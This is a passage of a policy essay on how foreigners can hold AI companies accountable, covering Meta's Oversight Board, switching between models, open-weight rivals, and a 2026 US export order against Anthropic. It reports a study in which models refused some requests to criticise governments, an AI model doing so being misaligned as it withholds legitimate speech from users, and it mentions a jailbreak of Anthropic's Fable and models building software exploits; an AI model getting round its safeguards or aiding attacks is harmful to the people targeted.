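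A case about gang violence in Haiti led to a different kind of improvement. Meta relies on "trusted partners", organisations and researchers in 113 countries, to alert it to dangerous posts that it would otherwise miss. The Board objected that Meta's response times varied widely, often during crises. Between the second quarters of 2022 and 2024, the share of cases that Meta resolved within five days rose from 69% to 81%, even though the partners were sending four times as much material. This may be the best evidence in the Board's favour, because slow responses were part of what went wrong in Myanmar and responding faster requires staff, whereas allowing more posts about martyrs or Khamenei required very little of Meta.

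### Where the Board's influence stopped

According to the five-year report, Meta has implemented 75% of the Board's more than 300 recommendations. The annual report gives a similar figure, 74%, but includes recommendations still in progress and those Meta describes as work it already does. Published evidence showed that Meta had fully implemented 60 of 317 recommendations (19%) and partially implemented another 47.

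The Board has had least influence over Meta's largest decisions. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would loosen its moderation and replace its fact-checking programme in the United States with Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate corrections to each other's posts. Meta did not consult the Board, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant' risks*. It later asked the Board which countries to leave out when it took Community Notes abroad.

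The Oversight Board's *Board Provides Country-Level Factors to Guide Community Notes Rollout*, published in March 2026, advised Meta not to introduce Community Notes in countries in crisis or protracted conflict. It also advised Meta to leave out countries with a history of organised disinformation at first, and repressive countries until it could show that it protected the users who write the notes. In September, Meta began testing the system in 16 Latin American countries, including Nicaragua and Venezuela. The International Fact-Checking Network complained that Meta was disregarding the Board's advice, according to Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*.

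That complaint may be premature. Users can't see the notes during the test, fact-checking continues for now, and the Board itself had wanted tests before any launch. But Meta has said it will start replacing fact-checkers in these countries once it is confident the notes work, and nobody in Nicaragua or on the Board can stop it.

Meta can leave a request from the Oversight Board unmet for years. After Brazil's 2022 presidential election, the Board asked Meta to publish measures of how well its election safeguards worked. In October 2026, the Board complained that Meta still published only counts of activity, such as the number of accounts it had removed (Oversight Board, 2026). By then, Brazil was holding another presidential election, and Meta had mistakenly restricted the advertising accounts of President Lula, one of the candidates.

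The Board can therefore do less about larger decisions. It is also the only body of its kind. When Meta set it up, some people hoped that other social media companies would join it or create their own, but none has. Carozza and Nossel recall that Elon Musk promised a diverse moderation council when he bought Twitter, and two months later dissolved its existing advisory council.

### AI companies' own rules

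AI companies also publish standards for how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. Carozza and Nossel call AI companies' content policies "paper-thin", because Meta's policy for its AI is just over three pages long, compared with about 80 for its social media rules. But these are rules for users, and the constitution and the Model Spec are far longer. A Kenyan can read either and point out where a model departs from it. However, when Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026, it said that the document covered its mainline, general-access models and that some specialised models did not fully fit it. The published standard may therefore not apply to the models that matter most to people who never use the products.

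In one respect, outsiders can find out more about AI models than they could about social media. Appel describes researchers struggling to get or keep access to platforms' data, whereas anyone can buy access to a commercial model and ask it the same question about a hundred governments. The Oversight Board did something like this in 2026, although it has no authority over AI companies other than Meta. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, it asked ten models from six developers for flyers and poems criticising governments and their leaders. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict speech and 14% of those about more permissive countries.

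The requests came from Australia, so a Thai exile in Melbourne could face the same restrictions as someone in Bangkok. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king when it refused to write a protest flyer about him. Other refusals cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, yet the same models wrote flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles. The Board tried only seven prompts, and developers change their models often, so the size of the gap may change.

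Nor could the Board tell what caused the refusals. The developers might have restricted the models deliberately, or the models might have picked up the pattern from training data. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is not reliable evidence either way. Someone in the exile's position can't tell which rule the developer has broken, or even whether anyone at the company made a decision. Facebook users now fare better. According to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), the company now notifies users in nearly all cases where it restricts a post for breaking local law. It began giving such reasons on the Board's recommendation.

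For severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, the leading developers publish *safety frameworks* that set out which dangerous capabilities they will test for and what precautions they will take if they find them. Each company writes its own framework, judges whether it has complied, and can change the terms. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This may be sensible, but a foreigner relying on the earlier requirements would have no say in the change.

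Some companies have asked the public to help write the standards. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 people propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They chose a representative sample of American adults, so nobody in Kenya took part. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results, and later added one principle, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its commercial models. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in various countries about its Model Spec. It adopted some of the changes they favoured and rejected others.

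A worldwide sample is fairer, but it gives each country very little influence. If a company drew 1,000 people at random from the world's population, about seven would be Kenyan. However the company chooses participants, they contribute only to the standard, and Anthropic and OpenAI were both free to ignore their answers.

### Outside testers

For the most dangerous capabilities, some outsiders get much better information than social media companies ever gave. Developers let METR, a non-profit in California, test models for their ability to carry out long tasks without human help. Foreign governments have also had access. In late 2024, the body now called the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. No British agency inspected Facebook's recommendation algorithm before Facebook launched it in Britain.

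But the institute tested Claude by agreement with Anthropic. It could report a dangerous result to the company and to British ministers, but it could not forbid the release. A developer that dislikes such scrutiny can give the testers less time or an earlier version of the model. It also has reasons to cooperate, because a test by government experts is useful to it and a refusal would look bad. These reasons are strongest where the government matters to the company. Kenya's government took part in the joint exercise on safeguards in ten languages described earlier, but that exercise used open-weight models, which the testers could use without anyone's permission.

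Outside testers also look mainly for catastrophic risks. They are much less likely to test whether a model treats Kenyan politics fairly or helps criminals defraud people in Swahili.

### What American state laws give a foreigner

The third test is harder to pass voluntarily, so American state laws may offer foreigners more hope. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Companies did not face this penalty for breaking their promises before, but they can still rewrite those promises if they publish the new version and their reasons.

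In principle, injuries to foreigners count under the law. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition doesn't require the victims to live in California, so 60 deaths in Mombasa would count as much as 60 in Fresno. But the threshold is so high that a false accusation against the bookkeeper, or a fraud that emptied her account, would fall far below it.

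A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law does not require anyone to tell the government of the country where the harm occurred. California's public records law does not cover the reports, and the office's yearly summary will leave out identifying details. Kenya's cybersecurity agency might therefore never learn of an incident reported to California.

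Only California's attorney general can sue for the fines. Injured people can't sue under the law, whether they live in California or abroad. But Californians elect the attorney general, who therefore has more reason to pursue a company that hurt people in Fresno than one that hurt people in Mombasa. In Grant and Keohane's terms, the law makes companies answer to an official to whom Californians have entrusted power, even though most of the people affected may live elsewhere.

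New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, cuts the usual deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 will be the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If an audit leads a developer to fix a model it also sells in Kenya, Kenyans are safer too, though they have no right to demand the fix.

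Ordinary lawsuits may help some foreigners more than these laws do. American law generally shields social media companies from liability for what their users post, but Carozza and Nossel report that legal experts largely agree it won't similarly protect chatbots' own output. If a chatbot falsely told the bookkeeper's clients that she had stolen from them, she might be able to sue its developer in an American court. But few Kenyans could afford such a suit, and the court could dismiss it on the ground that it should be heard in Kenya. Someone who lost their savings to an AI-assisted fraud would also have to prove which company's model the criminals had used.

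### Decisions that are hard to see or undo

The Oversight Board had unusually easy decisions to review. When Meta deletes a post, its author notices. If the Board finds that Meta was wrong, the company can restore the post within hours, at almost no cost and without affecting anyone else's posts. Few of the most important decisions involving AI are as easy to notice and reverse.

Appel points out that most moderation of generative AI happens before users see anything, and they may never know about it. If training leads a model to give someone a bland answer about her government, she has no deleted post to show a reviewer. Even if she could prove that the model was biased, the developer could not restore one missing answer the way Meta restores a post. It would have to adjust the model, which could also change the answers to other people's questions.

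Licensing decisions are out of reach for a different reason. A company's reviewers can protect foreigners from the company, but not from its home state. If Anthropic had had an oversight board with the same powers as Meta's when the Commerce Department issued its licensing order in June 2026, the board could not have ordered the company to restore the bookkeeper's access, because such orders do not bind a company when obeying them could break the law.

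Some harm is also permanent. Grant and Keohane observe that accountability always comes after the fact, although the fear of sanctions may restrain people beforehand. They contrast it with checks and balances, which prevent an action by requiring someone else's agreement first. Review after the fact works fairly well for a deleted post, since a few weeks offline usually do limited damage. But it works badly for a military strike, because a ruling can't reverse deaths and the terms on which a company supplied the AI may be secret. Foreigners would need a veto over such decisions, or at least a hearing beforehand. The closest equivalent in AI is testing before release by a body such as the UK institute, which has no veto.

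The Board's record is therefore a poor guide to how well voluntary review would protect foreigners from AI. It succeeded where decisions were visible, reversible and easy to correct, so such review would probably work less well for training, licensing or war. Its failures are a better guide, because Meta's shift to Community Notes was also a decision about how a whole system should work.

### Paying customers

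A good reply to this pessimism is that AI companies sell to banks, hospitals and governments, whose staff can test a model on their own work before they buy it. These customers can withhold payment, whereas most people who used Facebook paid nothing. Grant and Keohane count markets and reputation among the mechanisms of accountability, and here the market can pass all three tests. A Kenyan bank can write a standard of accuracy in Swahili into its contract and measure the results. If they fall short, the bank can stop paying or sue, which is a stronger remedy than any the Oversight Board has.

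The platform record supports this reply. Facebook's paying customers were its advertisers, and the hours it spent on brand safety show that it looked after them. But the advertisers cared about their brands, and the people of Myanmar gained little from that.

A Kenyan bank's contract would likewise do nothing for outsiders such as the translator in Accra. If the model translates the bank's documents well enough to satisfy the bank, she loses work. A small customer like the bookkeeper can't negotiate a contract. She accepts the standard terms or cancels her subscription, and cancelling puts pressure on the company only if she has an alternative.

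## Leaving, and whether there is a rival to leave for

People who dislike how an organisation treats them can complain or leave, which the economist Albert Hirschman called *voice* and *exit* in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Foreign subjects have a weak voice because hardly anyone has to act on what they say. They don't need a vote or a hearing to leave, though, and the possibility of leaving can protect even people who never do.

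Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best American model is worth $100 a month to the bookkeeper in Nairobi and a free rival is worth $85. Moving her templates and getting used to the rival would cost her another $5 a month, spread over the first year. Her exit cost is then $20 a month, which is also the most the company can charge her, because at $21 she would be better off leaving. The same limit covers anything else the company does to her. If it charges $12, it can let the model's Swahili get worse or impose an annoying new rule only if she would pay less than $8 a month to avoid the change. Even if she never leaves, the rival restrains the company, which could otherwise charge her up to $100.

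Exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's state railway went on performing badly even though lorries competed with it. The customers who would have complained most had already switched to lorries, and the railway did not depend on their fares. Something similar could happen if Kenya's largest banks began running their own models. An American company would lose the Kenyan customers best able to test its model's Swahili, and the bookkeeper would have to complain without their support.

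Leaving a company is also easier than escaping its government's control. If she moves from Anthropic to OpenAI, she escapes Anthropic's prices and rules, but the US government can restrict either company. To avoid US restrictions, she needs a model from another country or one she can run without the developer.

### What keeps people on a platform

Someone who leaves a service may lose contacts, data, and whatever the old service did better, and may have to spend time learning a replacement. For a Facebook user, the contacts matter most, because other sites can show photographs and messages just as well but her friends and family aren't on them.

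In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues measured how strongly other people's use of a platform keeps someone on it. In 2023, they ran experiments on TikTok and Instagram with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. TikTok users wanted $55 on average and Instagram users $47. The students had reason to answer honestly, because the payment offered was random and their answers determined only whether they accepted it.

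Judging by these sums, both services make their users better off. But the researchers then told the students that if the study recruited two-thirds of a university, all the participants there would deactivate together. When users imagined that the other participants were also being paid to leave, the price they asked fell to $39 for TikTok and $37 for Instagram. Finally, the researchers asked whether students would pay to have the whole group deactivated, themselves included. Among TikTok users, 60% were willing to pay, and the average user would have paid $24. Among Instagram users, 46% were willing to pay, and the average user would have paid $6.

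People can be willing to pay to abolish a service that they would also want to be paid to give up, as a little algebra shows. Let *u*(1, *X*) be the value of the service to a user when a share *X* of other people use it, and *u*(0, *X*) the value to a non-user in the same circumstances. Set *u*(0, 0), life without the service for anyone, at zero. The first question measures *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, *X*), which averaged $55 for TikTok. The last question measures *u*(1, *X*) alone, which averaged −$24. Subtracting the first from the last gives *u*(0, *X*) = −$79. Compared with a world without TikTok, students were $24 worse off using it but would have been $79 worse off not using it while others did, so it made sense to stay. For Instagram, the two figures are −$6 and −$53. These values are rough because the last question covered only participants at one university, and TikTok would have remained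 available everywhere else.

When asked why they still used the services, students most often mentioned a fear of missing out. They placed a large positive value on map apps, which do little harm to people without them, even when asked about the whole group, so their answers about social media did not simply reflect hostility to technology. The sample is a weakness because only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey, and 46% for Instagram, agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who agreed may differ from those who refused.

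These students all attended American colleges, so the trap also affects people in the platform's home country. But it helps explain why Facebook could treat foreigners badly and lose so few of them. Someone in Myanmar who left in disgust at the hate speech would have lost her contacts and still lived among people who were reading it.

### Chatbots and the organisations that depend on them

The bookkeeper's chatbot doesn't connect her with other people. If she switches to another, she loses her saved conversations and whatever the old one remembered about her clients, and she may spend a few evenings learning how the new one behaves. Individual users of AI will therefore be less captive than the Facebook precedent suggests, as long as there is a good rival.

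Software developers already switch between AI models a great deal. In a survey for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), half of the developers used both open-weight and closed models. Mozilla also tracks OpenRouter, a service that passes each request to whichever model the developer chooses. In August 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek overtook Google there in weekly requests, after Google had led for 51 weeks. Seven of the ten most used models that month were Chinese models with open weights. Facebook never experienced a comparable shift, although developers who use OpenRouter have picked a tool that makes switching easy, so they surely switch more readily than most customers.

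Organisations have more to move. Suppose Kenya's tax authority has built 400 procedures around one American model, and staff have adjusted each procedure's instructions until the results were reliable. Some procedures use agents (programs that act on the model's decisions) with permission to open taxpayers' files and send letters. The supplier stores each case's history in its own format, and the authority has promised a cloud company three years of spending in return for a discount. If retesting each procedure on a new model takes two working days, retesting them all takes 800, and the authority would still have to convert files and renegotiate contracts.

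AI could make some of this switching easier. A capable model can rewrite instructions for its replacement and convert the stored records. However, someone who knows Kenyan tax law must still check that the new model gets the law right, and the cloud contract still applies until it ends.

Mozilla's survey suggests that such practical matters hold organisations back more than the quality of the alternatives. Open-weight models reached production (regular use in a finished product) 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. When Mozilla asked 1,411 developers what made open models difficult, 27% named the cost of computing, 26% security and compliance, 24% maintenance and 23% deployment. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Mozilla campaigns for open software, so it might play down poor quality, but it had no obvious reason to publicise the other problems.

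The platform precedent probably understates how hard it will be for firms and ministries to leave an AI provider. A government department that closed its Facebook page lost a way to make announcements, whereas a tax authority that lost its AI model might be unable to collect taxes on time.

### How close the rivals are

How much capability a customer loses by leaving depends on the best alternative. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights within days. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) quickly tested how well it could hack. CAISI (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, while the previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 24%. The benchmark gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome and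 measures how far it gets in turning each into a working attack. The most serious outcome is running the model's own code on the target. K3 never managed this, while the leading models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times.

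The results are preliminary, and the comparison overstates how well the American models that foreigners can buy would perform. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their maximum capability, but a bank in Nairobi gets the version with safeguards. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

Open-weight models may also be unusually far behind closed ones in hacking, though testers disagree. *Open-weight models*, a running record by the research group Epoch AI, put the average gap at four months in the first part of 2026, but the hacking gap at six to seven months as of October. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the hacking gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was less far behind in hacking than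 overall. It matched a closed model from February in hacking, but only one from the previous December in overall ability.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate, measuring how long ago a closed model on public sale first reached the current score of the best open-weight model. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points on an index that combines several tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. By this measure, leaving American suppliers for a Chinese one means using a model about three months behind, while choosing an American open-weight model means using one about six months behind.

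These figures may overstate how capable the open-weight models are, because developers can tune a model to do well on published tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) suspects Moonshot of tuning K3 this way because the model struck him as brittle in places. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, but the private benchmark results make his suspicion more credible.

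The gap also varies with the type of work. Mozilla reports that K3 scored 88.3 on a test of operating a computer through typed commands, nearly the same as the best closed model's 88.8. On professional tasks graded by experts, Claude Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points, which on the usual scale means the graders would prefer its work about 63% of the time. The difference was much larger when models had to find several facts in a very long text. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 89% of the time and DeepSeek's V4-Pro 41%. A court with thousands of pages of evidence would notice these differences, though a bookkeeper writing letters to clients hardly would.

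Open-weight models also tend to be cheaper. AISI compared pairs of open-weight and closed models on hacking tasks that both models could complete every time. GLM-5.2 cost about $6 per task, while the closed model it matched cost $15. In another pair, DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost 28 cents and the closed model $12.50. For many customers, the saving would more than make up for using a model that is a few months behind.

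### What a few months are worth

A lag in months is a poor measure of the frontier premium, because the best models may improve a lot or a little in that time. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier, and in that time the best score on Raschka's index rose by about 31 points, to 368. If progress had been half as fast, the same lag would have left a gap of only about 15 points. Winter-Levy therefore treats the speed of progress and the size of the premium as the two things a middle power most needs to know, and combines them into four scenarios.

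In the "Adopt for Advantage" scenario, progress is slow and the premium is small, so foreigners lose little by leaving an American supplier, and the countries that use AI well gain the most from it. In "Transform or Die", progress is fast and the premium is small, so everyone can get powerful models, but institutions have to change quickly to keep up. In "Tiered Access", progress is slow and the premium is large, so those with access keep their privileges for years. The worst scenario for foreigners is "Chokepoint World", which combines fast progress with a large premium. More computing power keeps producing much better models, and American companies learn to prevent *distillation*, in which a rival trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. China falls steadily further behind, and the United States has the means and the motive to ration its best systems.

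In late 2026, AI seems to be improving quickly, and the most advanced models seem to have only a small advantage for most everyday uses. But the measurements above compare open-weight models only with closed models sold to the public. Winter-Levy describes Fable as a more limited public version of Mythos, Anthropic's most advanced model, so a government without access to Mythos is further behind than the public scores suggest.

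Writers also disagree, more fundamentally, about whether the best model is worth having. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, expects most countries without their own frontier models to bear all the risks of AI and get very little of the benefit. Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, scorns the idea that Europe is finished without frontier models, and argues that betting European industry on integration with American labs would only deepen the labs' hold over Europe. If she is right that Europe can prosper with less than the best, it can already leave the American labs. But if Leicht is right, a three-month lag could become very expensive once AI does a large part of the economy's work. The evidence so far fits Caffarra's view better for office work and Leicht's better for hacking, where a slightly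 stronger model can break into a system that a weaker one can't.

### Chips and data centres

Anyone may download an open-weight model, but not everyone has the hardware to run it. Kimi K3 needs 1.4 terabytes of memory even when compressed to half a byte per parameter, as much as 88 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. Smaller models need less memory but perform worse. According to Mozilla, the best model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the top score on a widely used index, and the best one that fits on a single graphics chip is 23 points below.

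For a narrow job, a small model can be enough. Mozilla describes East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal. No foreign company or government can switch that model off. Small models also improve quickly. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

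Larger tasks need data centres, and few countries have many. Woodward and Rogoyski put the American and Chinese share of the computing power behind frontier systems at about 90%. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which tracks chips through customs records, gives a lower figure, with 72% of AI computing power since 2022 ending up in the United States and about 10% in China. That leaves 18% for all other countries, and American companies own some of those chips too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which also run data centres abroad, held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. A Kenyan bank that switched from OpenAI to a Chinese model could therefore still be running it on machines rented from Microsoft.

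Running a model takes far less computing power than creating one, so Woodward and Rogoyski think that most states can realistically control how and where they run AI, but can't train frontier models at the leaders' pace. Leicht wants a group of allied democracies to try to train such models anyway. Reed reports that Leicht estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years. One year of that spending would roughly equal Kenya's annual economic output.

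Companies have noticed that governments want independence and are selling it to them. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) lists data centres, clouds and language models marketed to governments as "sovereign". The label can mean that citizens' data stays in the country, that the country's own courts have authority over the system, or that the model doesn't contradict the government. South Korea, for instance, pushed for national models after OpenAI's GPT-4 described some islets as disputed, though Seoul considers them plainly Korean.

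A purchase can meet one of these aims without meeting the others. Chang (2026) reports in *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors* that Stanford researchers found offers from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI often repackage dependence on American technology. The buyer gets more say over where the system is and whose law applies to it, but not over the underlying technology. Suppose Kenya bought a data centre for Nairobi through one of these offers. A Kenyan judge could order the operator to hand over a file, which might be a real improvement. But Kenya would still need American chips when the old ones wore out, and an American company's consent to use the next version of the model.

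Yew and colleagues compare these deals with the concessions under which American and British companies once controlled oil production in the Middle East. They acknowledge that the oil companies came to buy something the host country had, while AI companies come to sell. This puts a country buying AI in a weaker position than the oil states. A government that nationalised its oil fields still had the oil, but one that seized a foreign company's data centre would have chips that lose value every year and a model that nobody had to update.

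Some national projects offer an alternative. Singapore's SEA-LION model has outperformed leading companies' models on Indonesian languages, and a Swiss consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and published everything, including the training data. Neither has to match the most advanced models to be useful. A country can use such a model to protect its language and routine public services while still depending on foreign AI for the hardest tasks.

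### Is China an exit?

For anyone who wants to leave American suppliers without falling far behind, the best alternatives in late 2026 are Chinese, so a country that switches may only be replacing American hegemony with Chinese hegemony. The Chinese government sees the opportunity. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) recounts that on 17 July, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Xi Jinping offered to work with African, Latin American and Southeast Asian countries on AI through a new body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

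But published weights are hard to use to put pressure on a particular country. AISI points out that a developer can neither alter nor withdraw a model once others have downloaded it. Beijing also can't easily publish the next version for Tanzania and keep it from Kenya, since anyone can pass on a copy. It could put pressure on Kenya by other means, such as hosting, technical support and chips. With the weights themselves, it can only decide whether Chinese companies may keep publishing them, and stopping them would hurt friendly countries too.

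A downloaded copy of K3 would keep working after such a decision, but it would never improve. It would write the bookkeeper's letters as well in 2028 as in 2026. A bank that relied on it to find weaknesses in its own systems would be in trouble much sooner, because its attackers would have newer models. How long users could rely on the copy therefore depends on how much they need to keep up with other people.

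China's AI companies might stop publishing their models' weights even if Beijing wanted them to continue. Epoch AI estimates that the country's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. Publishing weights keeps prices down, because any hosting company can offer the same model for less than its developer charges. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its list price for the text its model produces to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the old level, which Mozilla records as the first such increase for an open model. Customers who disliked the increase could switch to another host, which helps them but makes it harder for DeepSeek to fund its next release.

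China's supply of computing power is another weakness. According to Epoch AI's estimate of November 2026, Huawei's large AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory chips. Its central estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025. If Chinese developers rely on American chips, and partly on distilling American models, the United States has some influence over how good the Chinese alternatives to its own products are.

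Washington could also make leaving harder. Mozilla notes that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that, as insurance, open-weight models are both more capable and more politically vulnerable than most people assume.

The best protection is probably to have more than one publisher of open weights. Woodward and Rogoyski note that American companies such as Meta pioneered open-weight releases before Chinese ones took the lead, and Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December 2026. Washington could no more recall an American open-weight model from a Kenyan data centre than Beijing could recall K3. If companies in two rival states keep publishing, neither state alone can remove the option of leaving.

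### People with nothing to cancel

Some people cannot leave an AI service because somebody else chose it. The bookkeeper applies for a loan, and the bank uses an American model to assess her. If she dislikes the result, she can try another bank, but that bank may use the same model. If she applies for a visa and the embassy uses AI to screen her, she cannot try another embassy. She might never find out which model was used.

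Making it easier for users to leave can make things worse for people in this position. The bookkeeper can run an open-weight model without asking anyone, and so can a criminal, who can also remove its safeguards. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at about $1,000 each. Nobody can ban a person who does this from using the model, because they can run it without going through a company.

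Competition can trap people as well. Suppose the translator in Accra would earn $1,000 a month if nobody used AI. Once her competitors use it, she earns $500 without it and $700 with it. She will pay $20 a month for a subscription that raises her earnings by $200, and the company will count her as a satisfied customer, but she is $320 a month worse off than if the product did not exist.

She is in the same position as the TikTok students, but for a different reason. The students were trapped because other people's use made life worse for anyone who abstained, so that *u*(0, *X*) was far below zero. No cousins or classmates keep her on AI, but other people's use of it can reduce her income if she abstains, and that loss may be much larger than a student's discomfort at missing out. The platform record badly understates how trapped people like her are, because someone looking only for network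 effects would conclude from it that she is free to leave.

It also suggests a remedy that isn't available to her. The students could escape if everyone at their university left TikTok at once, because most of the people they feared missing out on were at the university. Ghana could forbid its translators to use AI, but translators in other countries would keep using it, and her clients could hire them instead.

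## When the home state cuts off access

The translator in Accra can buy a subscription and earn back part of what AI has cost her, but only while the US government lets American companies sell to her. Social media users rarely had to worry about the US government cutting them off. Facebook wanted as many foreign users as it could get, and when a country lost a platform, its own government had usually blocked it. China blocked Facebook in 2009, and Myanmar's army, which had used Facebook against the Rohingya, blocked it after seizing power in 2021.

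The US government generally wanted foreigners to stay connected to social media. During Iran's protests in 2009, the State Department asked Twitter to postpone maintenance that would have taken the site down. The next year, the Treasury relaxed its sanctions so that companies could offer Iranians free messaging and social networking. There were exceptions. In 2019, for example, GitHub, a site where programmers share code, restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea to comply with American sanctions. But Washington never ordered a social media company to shut out foreigners in general, whereas in June 2026 it gave an AI company nearly the same order.

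### The shutdown of June 2026

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to a small group of partners to help them defend computer systems, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

Two days later Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way round the safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also contacted the administration. An official said the administration spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government rang at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received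 a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence to supply either model to any foreigner anywhere, including those living in the United States or on its own staff. Fable's users had lost access to it by about 10 p.m.

Lutnick's order let Americans at home keep using the models, but they lost access because Anthropic couldn't tell who they were. A website can usually guess a visitor's country from her internet address, but not her nationality, and the order depended on both. A Kenyan student in Texas had to lose Fable while her American flatmate could keep it, but both would have the same address. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Since the order took effect at once, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

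On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the Mythos licence requirement for organisations listed in an attachment to a second letter. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts their number at more than 100, all American companies or government agencies. The exemption also covered their foreign employees, so a Kenyan engineer at an approved American bank could use Mythos even though Kenya's central bank could not.

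The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, counts 18 days of shutdown and dates Fable's return to 30 June, when the controls ended, rather than 1 July, when customers regained access. Mythos took longer to reach foreigners. When the controls ended, Anthropic had restored it only to American organisations and was still working with the government to widen access to its other partners, including those abroad.

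OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, without any such order. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model to only about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI objected that this kept its best tools from cyber defenders and "global partners", among others, and should not become normal. After further government tests, it released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted".

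### Whether the order was justified

Officials had a serious case for acting on 12 June. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Only safeguards kept the public from using that ability, and Anthropic accepted that no safeguards were likely to be perfect. If someone had found a way round them within two days, others might find more dangerous ones.

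Lutnick wrote that there was an unacceptable risk of military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern obtaining the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic already kept both models from America's adversaries, but a spy could get access through a company in a friendly country. Semafor reported that officials worried about a Mythos partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. This may help explain why the order made no exception for allies.

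The government also said it had tried gentler methods. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said officials had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the fault or withdraw Fable, and that he had refused. In *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, Bracy reports an official's claim that the controls were a last resort "after begging them for hours to work with us".

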